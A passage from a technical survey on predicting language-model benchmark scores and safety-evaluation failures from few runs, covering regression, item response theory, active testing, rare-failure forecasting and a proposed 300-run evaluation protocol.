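where I is the identity matrix. On a benchmark of 1,200 questions, a 5% subset has 60 questions, so 30 source models have to determine 60 weights. XᵀX then has no inverse, the same obstacle that blocks Fisher's linear discriminant with gene data. Adding λ to its diagonal removes the obstacle.

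Bowyer and colleagues got better results on pass-or-fail benchmarks with a version called kernel ridge regression, which also uses every pair of questions as a feature. Sixty questions add 1,770 pairs, but the computation needs only a 30-by-30 table of similarities between source models. Adding combinations of three or four questions made predictions worse, probably because of overfitting.

With 30 source models and 5% of the questions, this combination gave smaller errors and more accurate rankings than the existing methods. With 10% of the questions, its root-mean-square error on seven benchmarks was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 points for averaging a random set of questions of the same size. With 15 source models, the selection method often could not identify the informative questions, and a method based on item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty, had lower errors.

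The chosen questions were also more stable than those of competing methods when the source models changed. Bowyer and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that the overlap between lists is what chance would give, and 1 means that the lists are identical. For two lists of k items out of N, with r items in common, the measure is

(r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

On this scale, the lists of 70 breast cancer genes that Ein-Dor and colleagues compared would score about 0.48 when two samples shared most of their patients, and 0.16 when the researchers drew patients with replacement.

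### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

All these results come from a favourable set-up. Bowyer and colleagues picked source models from across the whole range of scores, so most test models had source models scoring both above and below them. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested prediction without that advantage. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models.

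One comparison used randomly chosen source and target models. The other used the worst-scoring half of the models as sources and the best 30% as targets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true scores, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
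| Random questions with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The methods that worked best for similar models were among the worst for stronger ones, and none of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average of random questions. Quadrupling the number of questions more than halved the error of the plain average but cut the ridge regression's error by less than a fifth. Most of the ridge regression's error must therefore come from applying the wrong relationship, not from having too few questions.

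Bowyer and colleagues found the same for their own method when they trained on the bottom half of models and tested on the top 30%. These figures are for 30 source models and 10% of the questions. The last two columns give the share of model pairs that the method ranked in the wrong order.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Wrong pairs, similar | Wrong pairs, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
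| Chosen questions with kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

Training on the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half reduced the regression's error only to 8.6 points.

The likely cause is that the method favours questions of medium difficulty for the source models. A much stronger model may pass nearly all of them, and the regression cannot distinguish between models that pass every question. Ridge regression also pulls predictions towards the average of the source models. Even in the favourable set-up, the method tended to underestimate the strongest models slightly and overestimate the weakest slightly.

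The sizes of the errors fit this explanation. When errors scatter evenly around zero, their average size is usually about 80% of their root mean square. The ratio was about 80% for similar models but 93% for stronger ones, as would happen if the method underestimated most of the stronger models by roughly the same amount.

Prediction error rose much less for models from a new developer than for models at a new level of ability. In another test, Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen's or Google's, and predicted their scores from the rest. Their method's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. Newness alone does not make a model hard to predict if it resembles the source models in how well it performs and which questions it fails.

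The two papers disagree about how much the choice of questions matters. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt consider it relatively unimportant, because a regression on random questions did nearly as well as one on the best of 10,000 random sets. In Bowyer and colleagues' tests on similar models, such a search gave an error of 2.3 points, while choosing questions by relevance and redundancy gave 1.9. That 0.4-point gain is small compared with the loss of more than nine points on stronger models.

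In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results for similar models, the best regression was off by 2.7 points on average with 50 questions, and the plain average by 3.3 points with 100. This contradicts their claim that a plain average with twice as many questions beats every method, even for such models. The claim does hold for stronger models, where doubling the number of random questions is a better use of money than any regression.

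### Correcting a random sample

The one method that improved on the plain average in both settings was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a technique from the statistics of missing data. It learns from the new model's own answers instead of relying on a rule fitted to older models' scores:

1. Run the new model on n questions chosen at random from the N in the benchmark.
2. Fit a ridge regression in which each case is one of these n questions, the features are the source models' results on it, and the label is the new model's result.
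3. Use the regression to predict the new model's result on every question, including the n it has answered.
4. Start from the new model's average on the n questions, and add (1 − n/N) times the difference between the average prediction for the unanswered questions and the average prediction for the answered ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model passes 62% of a random 50. The sample happened to include too many easy questions, so the regression predicts an average of 62% on those 50 and 58% on the other 950. The estimate for the full benchmark is 62 + 0.95 × (58 − 62), or 58.2%.

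Adding the same amount to every prediction would not change this estimate, because the correction uses only the difference between the two averages. If the source models' results carry no information about the new model, the predictions will be roughly the same for every question, so the correction will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the plain average. As the number of random questions grows, the estimate approaches the true score no matter how poor the regression is.

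AIPW helps more when the regression predicts individual answers better. On a large benchmark, it multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error by only 13%.

With 50 questions, AIPW's error was on average 30.4% lower than the plain average's for similar models. For stronger models, it was on average 12.6% lower, and AIPW did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2.3%.

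Zhang, Dorner and Hardt then measured how closely each new model resembled the source models. They took the share of questions on which two models both passed or both failed, and adjusted it for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each pass 80% of questions would agree on 68% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. Nearly every method, including AIPW, made larger errors on models less similar to the source models, but the plain average did not. On a large image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions was more accurate overall than the plain average with 100, but less accurate on the models least similar to the source models.

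### Shared structure across 133 benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks are closely related, so it may be possible to predict a new model's scores from few measurements. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in the table had a score, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), a scale on which a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to about 93%. It then predicts each cell as

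overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. A table that such products can reproduce has rank 2. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores and tried to recover them with tables of different rank, rank 2 gave the lowest error.

They interpret the first factor as general capability, because all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. Its role is similar to that of proliferation in the breast cancer signatures. The second factor has coding and long-document tasks at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

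Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in each complete block of the table. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of these blocks had only seven models and ten benchmarks, and two factors can explain much of the variation in a table that small even when its numbers are random.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data from models released earlier. With five of each new model's scores revealed, the median error was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6.

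These last two figures understate the error in predicting an unmeasured score, because they count each revealed score as an error of zero. If ten of a model's 24 known scores are revealed, the median of all 24 errors lies between the second and third smallest of the 14 prediction errors. The reported error of 3.9 points with five chosen benchmarks has the same problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose those five using the same table they tested them on, and they warn that this figure does not show how well the same benchmarks would work for other models.

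Still, BenchPress worked far better on new releases than the regressions on individual questions did on stronger models. Differences between the tests could explain this. A newer model is not always stronger than every older one, and a median does not show how large the worst errors are. A benchmark score averages many questions, so it is less likely than a single question to reach its ceiling.

However, BenchPress has the same basic weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos state that it cannot make reliable predictions for a model if no other model in the table has a similar pattern of strengths. Its errors rose when they removed the models most like the target. Its predictions for the newest third of models were also worse when it learned from the oldest third instead of the middle third.

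Evaluators can recognise some unreliable predictions in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second predictor to estimate the error in each cell from the disagreement between several methods and the amount of related data. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error had a median error of 1.8 points. An evaluator could use these estimates to decide which benchmarks to run.

### New prompts for the same model

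A failure predictor can have the same difficulty when the model stays the same and only the prompts change. High scores on held-out prompts are weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds of prompts if all the prompts come from one benchmark. For example, in *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that used activations to predict whether answers were correct reached an AUROC of about 0.9 at best, but its training and held-out questions came from the same benchmark.

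Tests across datasets suggest that a predictor carries over best to new prompts that require similar skills. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other datasets of factual questions, but they did much worse on mathematical reasoning. Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), likewise found that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one task often failed on tasks that needed different skills. A probe may therefore learn to detect something closer to whether the model knows a fact than to whether it will answer correctly in general.

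An evaluator can test for this by holding out whole topics instead of random prompts. With six topics of 50 prompts each, the evaluator trains on five topics, tests on the sixth, and repeats until each topic has been held out once. If 15 of the 50 held-out prompts fail, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so testing on a single topic can detect a large drop in AUROC but not a modest one. The average over all six topics is more precise, but it covers only topics the evaluator thought to include, and users may send prompts on other topics.

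Changing how the evaluator scores runs can also change which questions count as failures. Bowyer and colleagues chose programming questions using the chance that one attempt passes, then used those questions to predict the chance that at least one of up to 64 attempts passes. A question of medium difficulty with one attempt may be easy with 64, so the most informative questions for predicting one attempt may be a poor choice for predicting many. With 10% or 15% of the questions, their method did worse than an older one that picks questions representative of the whole benchmark.

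Moving to a new model is even harder for a predictor that uses activations. Each model learns its own internal representation, so the 500th activation in one model has no particular connection to the 500th in another, and a probe's weights can't be reused across models. *Learning More from Less* trains a separate conversion for each source model, followed by a shared network that reduces every model's activations to 32 numbers. But training each conversion requires labelled answers from that model.

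A predictor that uses only the prompt's text or other models' results can be applied to a new model without conversion. The regression inside AIPW is one such predictor, since it uses older models' results to forecast which questions a new model will pass. Combined with the formula for the standard error, the gains that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured imply that its forecasts correlate with the actual results at very roughly 0.7 when the new model is similar to the older ones and 0.5 when it is stronger. These values apply after the regression has seen 50 of the new model's answers. An old predictor with no answers from the new model would probably do worse, so an evaluator should run the new model on a random sample of prompts before relying on the predictor.

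## How to get more from a few hundred evaluation runs

An evaluator can rerun a prompt, write new prompts, and look up how other models did on the same prompts. Gene-expression researchers had no such options for a cancer patient's outcome, which happens once and can take years to observe. Each option eases some of the limits they faced but leaves others in place.

| What the evaluator can do | What this relaxes | What it leaves |
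|---|---|---|
| Run a prompt again | Noise in the label, because repeated runs estimate the prompt's failure probability | The number of distinct prompts, and so the risk of fitting noise |
| Write new prompts | The shortage of cases for training and testing | Resemblance among prompts by one writer, and differences from what users send |
| Use other models' results | The need to learn from scratch which prompts are hard | Failures peculiar to the new model, and weak predictions for models stronger than the old ones |

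The last option has no real counterpart in medicine. Kim could pool eight breast cancer data sets, but each tumour still belonged to one patient. Having forty models answer one question is more like having forty patients with the same tumour. None of the options prevents selection bias.

### More prompts or more runs per prompt

If new prompts are cheap, an evaluator should usually spend 300 runs on 300 different prompts. Repeated runs of one prompt are correlated, which reduces the effective sample size for estimating a failure rate. The same is true for training a predictor, even though single runs give noisier labels. Suppose a feature has a correlation of c with the prompts' failure probabilities. Its correlation with labels averaged over m runs is

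c × √(m r / (1 + (m − 1)r)),

where r is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With c = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the number of prompts times the square of this correlation, a rough guide to how well the feature stands out from noise, is 24 for 300 prompts run once and 8 for 60 prompts run five times. The extra prompts more than make up for the noisier labels.

Repeats make more sense when experts have to write and check each prompt. If a new prompt costs C times as much as a run, the most precise estimate of the failure rate for a given budget comes from about

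m = √(C(1 − r)/r)

runs per prompt, a standard result for surveys that sample people in clusters. With C = 10, this gives about three runs when r is 0.5 and about two when r is 0.74.

Repeats are also needed to find out whether a particular prompt ever fails. A prompt with failure probability p passes N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Failure probability | Chance of passing 5 runs | Chance of passing 150 runs |
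|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | Almost 0% |
| 45% | 5% | Almost 0% |

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/N) on the failure probability of a prompt that has never failed in N runs. After five clean runs, the failure probability could be as high as 45%. After 150, the bound is 2%. Evaluators can rarely run every prompt 150 times, so they must choose which ones to examine closely.

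### Finding failures that five runs miss

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested whether a predictor can make that choice. They ran two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, five times on each of the 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful or failed to refuse a harmful task. They then ran every prompt another 150 times.

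| Result | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the first 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in the later 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in the first 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in the later 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the later 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

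Five runs per prompt measured the overall failure rate well but missed about half of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and most of the prompts that later failed for Gemma.

Broadwater and Broadwater trained their predictor on the first five runs only. The predictor was a series of 120 small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It used 1,059 features per prompt: 1,024 embedding coordinates and 35 text properties, such as length and readability. Broadwater and Broadwater kept all prompts with the same intent in the same fold. They then ranked the apparently clean prompts by predicted risk and counted how many in the top tenth failed in the later runs.

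For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth by risk score failed (40.8%), which is 2.54 times the rate among all the apparently clean prompts (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, which is 1.87 times the base rate (1.34 to 2.36). The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they don't account for similarity between prompts with the same intent or for variation from retraining. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low risk score does not mean that a prompt is safe.

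Much simpler methods came close. The table gives the failure rate in the top tenth as a multiple of the base rate.

| How the clean prompts were ranked | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with embedding and text properties | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Average similarity to the 5 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
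| Decision trees with text properties only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression with embedding and text properties | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The two similarity scores need no fitted weights, only an embedding and a list of prompts that have already failed. An evaluator with few labels could therefore start with one of these scores.

The judge is a weak point in the study. One author marked 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 80%. The author accepted 17 of the 90 answers that the judge marked as failures and rejected 19 of the 100 that it marked as safe. If those 100 were typical, many of the apparently clean prompts had already failed. The same judge marked both sets of runs, so the predictor may partly have learned which prompts confuse the judge.

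The results also come from thousands of prompts, and the first stage alone took 28,470 runs per model. Broadwater and Broadwater tried a smaller benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts and up to 25 runs per prompt. In one version, 277 prompts passed the first five runs and 21 of them failed later. The 28 prompts with the highest predicted risk included three of the 21. A random pick of 28 would include at least three about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the method works at that size. At a failure rate like Gemma's on AIRBench, running 300 prompts five times each would produce only four or five failed prompts to learn from.

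### Stating and justifying outside information

An evaluator with too few labels needs information from other sources. Dougherty and Dalton require an analyst to state this prior knowledge as an "uncertainty class", the set of populations that could have produced the data. The smaller this class, the fewer cases the analyst needs. If the analyst also gives each population in the class a probability, the data can update those probabilities, and the error estimate is the expected error under the updated probabilities.

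Specifying a class of possible populations, with probabilities assigned to them, can make error estimates from a small sample much more accurate. In one simple model that sorts cases into bins, the root-mean-square (RMS) error of such an estimate is at most 1/(2√n), even though all n cases also train the rule. For 300 cases, that limit is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a separate test set of 100. In a simulation with 30 cases, the estimate's RMS error was less than half that of leave-one-out cross-validation. But these results assume that the real population comes from the stated class with the stated probabilities. If it does not, the estimate can be wrong without any warning, so the analyst also has to justify the assumptions.

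The methods below rely on different assumptions, and some are much easier to justify than others.

### Measuring difficulty on other models

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, combines results from many test-takers to estimate how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that model i passes prompt j is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and βⱼ is the prompt's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a prompt whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance on one that is 2 units easier.

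To forecast a new model's failures, an evaluator would:

1. Fit abilities and difficulties to other models' results on the prompts.
2. Keep the difficulties fixed, run the new model on some of the prompts, and find the ability that makes its results most likely.
3. Put that ability and the difficulty of any other prompt into the formula.

The new model adds one unknown number, its ability, instead of 4,096 weights. The standard error of that ability is about 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of passing each prompt. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15 over 300 prompts, the standard error is 0.15. An error of that size would move a predicted 50% chance by less than 4 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues describe a version that replaces θᵢ − βⱼ with αⱼθᵢ − βⱼ. The αⱼ lets some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, but it also has to be estimated from the other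 models' results.

The Rasch model assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every model. Shi and Assunção found little specialisation among models in software repair, which is some evidence for this. The assumption looks less safe for harmful requests. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, ranking prompts by length helped find Gemma's hidden failures but did worse than chance for Qwen, so the two models seem to fail on different kinds of prompt.

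An evaluator can check the assumption one topic at a time. If the model is predicted to pass 80% of 50 chemistry prompts, the expected number of passes is 40, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A result of 30 would be strong evidence that the difficulties do not fit this model.

### Predicting the difficulty of new prompts

A newly written prompt has no results from other models, so Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026, *Agent Psychometrics*) predicted difficulty from the task itself. They estimated each task's difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to public results on four coding benchmarks, then used ridge regression to predict that difficulty from the task's features. The features were either an embedding or 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The table shows how well the predictions separated passes from failures on held-out tasks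 from SWE-bench Verified.

| Information about the task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, only each agent's average success rate | 0.718 |
| Ratings based on the problem statement alone | 0.786 |
| Embedding of the problem statement and reference solution | 0.824 |
| Ratings based on the statement, solution, tests and code repository | 0.840 |
| Embedding and ratings combined | 0.841 |
| Difficulty fitted to all results, including the held-out ones | 0.945 |

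Adding the embedding to the 15 ratings raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so each fold trained on about 400 cases, not many more than in the running example. But many agents had attempted each task, which made the difficulty labels far more reliable than labels from single runs. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that fixed properties of the code change, the repository and the prompt predict whether agents succeed.

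An evaluator with one model should not expect to match Ge and colleagues' AUROC of 0.841, because it compares runs by different agents and part of it comes from knowing which agents are better. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) measured this effect on another set of results. Assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, even though this cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. With one model and one benchmark, both methods would score 0.5.

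Applying these predictions to new material assumes that the same features make tasks hard there too. Ge and colleagues tested this by training on three benchmarks and predicting results on a fourth. The ratings scored 0.696 on one held-out benchmark and 0.743 on another, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for the agents' average success rates alone. These results partly support the assumption, and Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

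They also tried choosing tasks one at a time, always taking the task with the predicted chance of success, p, closest to 50%. Such a task gives the most information about a model's ability, because p(1 − p) is largest there. They started from a guess based on other results for the same language model and the same agent software. The guess gave about as much information as ten random tasks, but random selection had caught up after roughly 40 tasks. With 300 runs, choosing tasks this way would barely improve the estimate of ability.

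### Using a few ratings instead of thousands of features

Difficulty estimates from item response theory depend on which models were tested, so they can become outdated as models improve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this by defining difficulty without reference to any model. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the amount of work a question requires. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A 19th number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

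They then predicted whether each of 15 language models would answer each question correctly. They compared a predictor that used the 19 numbers with one that used average word embeddings and with a language model fine-tuned on the questions' text. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models, from the study's 2025 preprint.

| Held-out questions | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
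|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they worked better on new ones. Word embeddings were worse than guessing on new benchmarks, though they were an old, simple type and a modern embedding might do better. The ratings also became less reliable for the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1. The AUROC of the predictions for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think the lack of very hard questions was one reason.

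This method meets Dougherty and Dalton's demand better than a probe does, because anyone can read the rubrics and dispute them. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, five people's ratings agreed with each other at an average of 0.83, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with their final consensus at an average of 0.86. But ratings can be consistent without predicting failure. The evidence that these ratings predict it comes from the tests on new tasks and benchmarks, so an evaluator with a very different kind of prompt would need to test them again.

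The predictor also trained on about 14,500 labelled questions. Under Riley and colleagues' formula, a regression with 19 features and no penalty would need about 1,400 prompts if half of them fail. In the preprint, six ratings predicted almost as well as all 19, but those six were chosen for their importance in the full predictor. An evaluator with 300 prompts could choose about four ratings in advance, which is as many as the formula allows, or add several together into one score. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the ratings to choose a small set of questions that represents a whole benchmark.

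### Active testing

Outside information can also help an evaluator decide which prompts to run. Active testing picks prompts that should make the estimated failure rate more precise, then corrects for not having picked them evenly. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a version for models that write free-form answers:

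1. Run a small, cheap model ten times on every prompt in the pool and measure how much its answers differ in meaning.
2. Put the prompts on which all ten answers agree into one group, and divide the rest into four equal groups by how much the answers differ.
3. Decide how many prompts the expensive model will answer from each group, giving more to groups that are large or likely to have mixed results.
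4. Choose prompts at random within each group, measure the failure rate in each, and average these rates in proportion to the groups' sizes.

The ideal number of runs for a group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Liu and colleagues replace the unknown standard deviation with √(a(1 − a)) + 0.75, where a is the average share of the small model's answers that match its most common answer. The square root is always between 0 and 0.5, so a prompt in one group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as a prompt in another.

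Suppose a pool has two groups of 1,000 prompts, with failure rates of 5% and 50%. The table shows the standard error of the overall failure rate after 300 runs.

| How the evaluator chooses prompts | Runs in each group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | About 150 and 150 | 2.6 points |
| The same number from each group | 150 and 150 | 2.2 points |
| By Neyman allocation | 91 and 209 | 2.1 points |

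Most of the gain comes from forming the groups, not from the uneven allocation.

On four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. A 28% reduction makes the typical error about 15% smaller. On average, they needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision, so 300 labels would give about the same precision as 390 randomly sampled ones. The evaluator must run the small model ten times on the whole pool, so the method is worthwhile only if most of the cost comes from running the expensive model or marking its answers.

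Active testing depends least on its assumptions being right. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the prompts, provided that each group gets at least one run and the choice within it is random. If the small model predicts the expensive model's results poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. Poor predictions can do much more damage to the estimate from an earlier method, which gives more weight to results from prompts that were less likely to be selected. A failure on a prompt that was easy for the small model can then dominate the estimate. When Liu and colleagues adapted that method to free-form answers, it did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

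*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose prompts and adds a running estimate of how accurate active testing is on the problem at hand. An evaluator could use this estimate to decide whether to continue active testing or return to random sampling.

The same sample can be used to train a failure predictor. It will usually contain more hard prompts than a random sample, and so more failures, which makes an AUROC more precise when failures are rare. But the evaluator has to weight the prompts by their groups before claiming that the score applies to the whole pool.

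### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures matter even if they happen once in 100,000 prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest failure probability among many prompts from the failure probabilities of a few. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores.
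3. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest failure probability among n prompts.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts the highest failure probability p is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. Then −ln p is 6.9 for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 4.6 for the top 1 in 1,000, so it falls by a third when the number of prompts rises tenfold. If this continues, −ln p will be 3.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for the worst of 100,000, which gives forecast failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

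Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that assumed all the scores followed a normal distribution.

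These tests needed few requests partly because Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's word probabilities. When they counted any useful answer as a failure, they had to sample at least 100 answers per request, so 100 requests would take at least 10,000 runs. An evaluator who runs 300 requests once each can only estimate each request's failure probability as zero or one, and could not fit the line to those estimates. At this scale, the method is therefore practical only when the evaluator has access to the model's word probabilities and the failure corresponds to a specific answer.

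Jones and colleagues state that their method assumes the extreme scores follow the straight line and future requests come from the same population as the test requests. They justify the first assumption with mathematical results on extreme values and with tests at up to 1,000 times the original number of requests, but they did not test the second. People who misuse a model may change their requests when one kind fails, so the forecast cannot by itself establish that a model is safe to release. The forecast also depends on only ten scores, which makes it sensitive to which prompts the evaluator happened to test.

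### A protocol for 300 runs

The best use of 300 runs depends on the decision they will inform. This protocol is for an evaluator who wants to rank new prompts by how likely one particular model is to fail them. It is a proposal based on the evidence above, not an established standard.

1. Write down the decision the ranking will serve, the kinds of prompt it will cover, the exact model and settings, and what counts as a failure. Fix the judge's threshold.
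2. Choose one score based on outside information and compute it before running the model. If other models have answered the prompts, use their failure rates or a fitted difficulty. Otherwise, use a short list of ratings combined in a fixed way. Write down why the score should apply to this model.
3. List the layers, penalties and types of predictor to try, and choose the main measure of success.
4. Draw 300 prompts at random from the intended population and run each once. Put variants of one prompt in the same group. If only 60 tasks exist, run each five times and treat each task as a group.
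5. Set aside about 100 prompts for the final test, keeping groups whole.
6. Train on the other 200, making every choice inside nested, grouped folds. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels to check for leaks.
7. Test the final predictor and the baselines once on the 100 prompts.

The evaluator fixes the outside score before the first run, so it needs no training labels and all 300 prompts can be used to test it. If the model fails on 30% of the prompts and the score's AUROC is 0.75, the standard error of that AUROC is 0.033, compared with 0.057 for a trained predictor with the same AUROC on 100 test prompts.

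If only 5% of prompts fail, the 100 test prompts will contain about five failures, and the standard error for the trained predictor will be about 0.13. The evaluator should then skip training, test only the outside score, using all 300 prompts, and spend any further money on prompts that are more likely to fail.

A trained probe should beat several simpler methods on the same test prompts.

| Baseline | What it may mean if the probe does no better |
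|---|---|
| Prompt length or word counts | The activations add nothing to surface features of the text |
| Average failure rate of the prompt's topic | The probe only recognises topics |
| Share of failures among the most similar training prompts | The evaluator can use a method with no fitted weights |
| The outside score | The 200 training labels added nothing useful |

To compare two methods, the evaluator can resample the test prompts a few thousand times, again keeping groups whole, and calculate the difference in AUROC each time. With 30 failures among 100 prompts, if the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of about 0.057, so the probe's AUROC would need to be about 0.11 higher to show a clear advantage. If the difference is smaller, the simpler method is the safer choice.

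The evaluator should report the numbers of prompts, groups, runs and failures, and the AUROC with its interval. If the test set covers several topics, the report should also include the AUROC for pairs of prompts on the same topic. It should give the number of failures in the top tenth of the ranking, to help readers decide how many answers to check. It should also list every method and setting tried, including those the evaluator abandoned, and give the evidence for the outside score. Finally, it should state that the scores compare different prompts, not runs of the same prompt.

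Finally, the evaluator should check the judge by hand, reviewing every marked failure and a random sample of the passes. If a person checks 50 passes and finds no mistakes, up to 5.8% of the passes could still be failures. With 210 passes, that would be about 12 missed failures, enough to affect both the training labels and the final test.
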